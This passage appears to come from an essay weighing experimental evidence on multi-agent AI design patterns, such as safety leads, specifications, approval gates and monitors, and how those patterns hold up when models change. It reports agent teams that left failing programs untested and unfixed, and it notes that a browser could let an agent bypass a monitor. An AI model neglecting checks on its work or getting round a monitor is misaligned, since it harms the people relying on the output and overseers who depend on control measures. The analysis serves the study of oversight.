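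Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' poor results largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Coders who had finished their own part often didn't run the complete program on real data, and those who saw it fail were less likely to fix it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant.

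This explanation is plausible for sepsis but not proved, because the researchers did not control which agents tested the program. They also had a Claude model record these behaviours from the transcripts after telling it how each run had turned out. The model had to support each finding with a quotation, but it may still have looked harder for neglect in the runs that ended badly.

A higher safety score also doesn't necessarily mean a better program. A program that treated all 100 patients would catch every case of sepsis, at four times the budget. The specification seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program. More caution may be the right choice for sepsis, but a catalogue entry should list it as a drawback.

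In another experiment, teams of AI agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics scores of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent. Another Claude model assigned the scores.

The study as a whole is still far better evidence than most catalogues offer. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random and published the ones that failed, which a catalogue of successful practice would leave out. A sensible author might recommend group chat and mutual review from experience.

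### When the model or the workplace changes

Milosevic and Rabhi write, "Specific models evolve rapidly; architectural patterns endure." This is a reasonable hope for patterns that software enforces. Dongol's fence theorem covers any model whose lapses fit its conditions, so a company doesn't need a new proof each time it changes models. But the guarantee can stop applying even if the model stays the same, because the theorem's assumptions no longer hold if an update lets the agent remember emails from earlier sessions or gives it a browser that bypasses the monitor.

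Patterns that depend on how a model behaves can become outdated much faster. On the sepsis task, teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about one point below a single agent, while teams running on the more capable Mythos Preview scored 59 points below. A company that had tested its team only on Sonnet 4.6 would have seen no need for a safety lead. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap, though: on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A safety lead alone raised the sepsis score by 79 points on Mythos Preview but had no effect on Opus 4.1.

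A newer model sometimes makes a pattern more attractive. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their separate channel reduced usefulness less for stronger models, so a company that rejected the pattern as too restrictive might reasonably try it again with a stronger model. An approval gate may work less well with a newer model, because a faster agent makes more requests and the reviewer has no more time to read them.

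Results from AI teams are even harder to apply to human workplaces. Hyperdimensional's blog post *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* describes how NASA's safety teams raised concerns about the problems that later destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and how NASA ignored them. The safety lead in Srinivasan's experiment could rewrite anyone's code without asking. A company that copies the job title but not that power has adopted a different pattern, and the experiment isn't evidence that this pattern works.

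A company can at least repeat the test with AI teams when it changes models. Scores vary so much between runs that 30 runs per arrangement would reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more on the sepsis task. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 runs per arrangement, which is feasible with software but far more than the 32 teams in the banking experiment on security patterns. A hospital or bank can't run its own staff through the same week 120 times, so it will have to rely on smaller tests, such as planted errors, and repeat them after each change.
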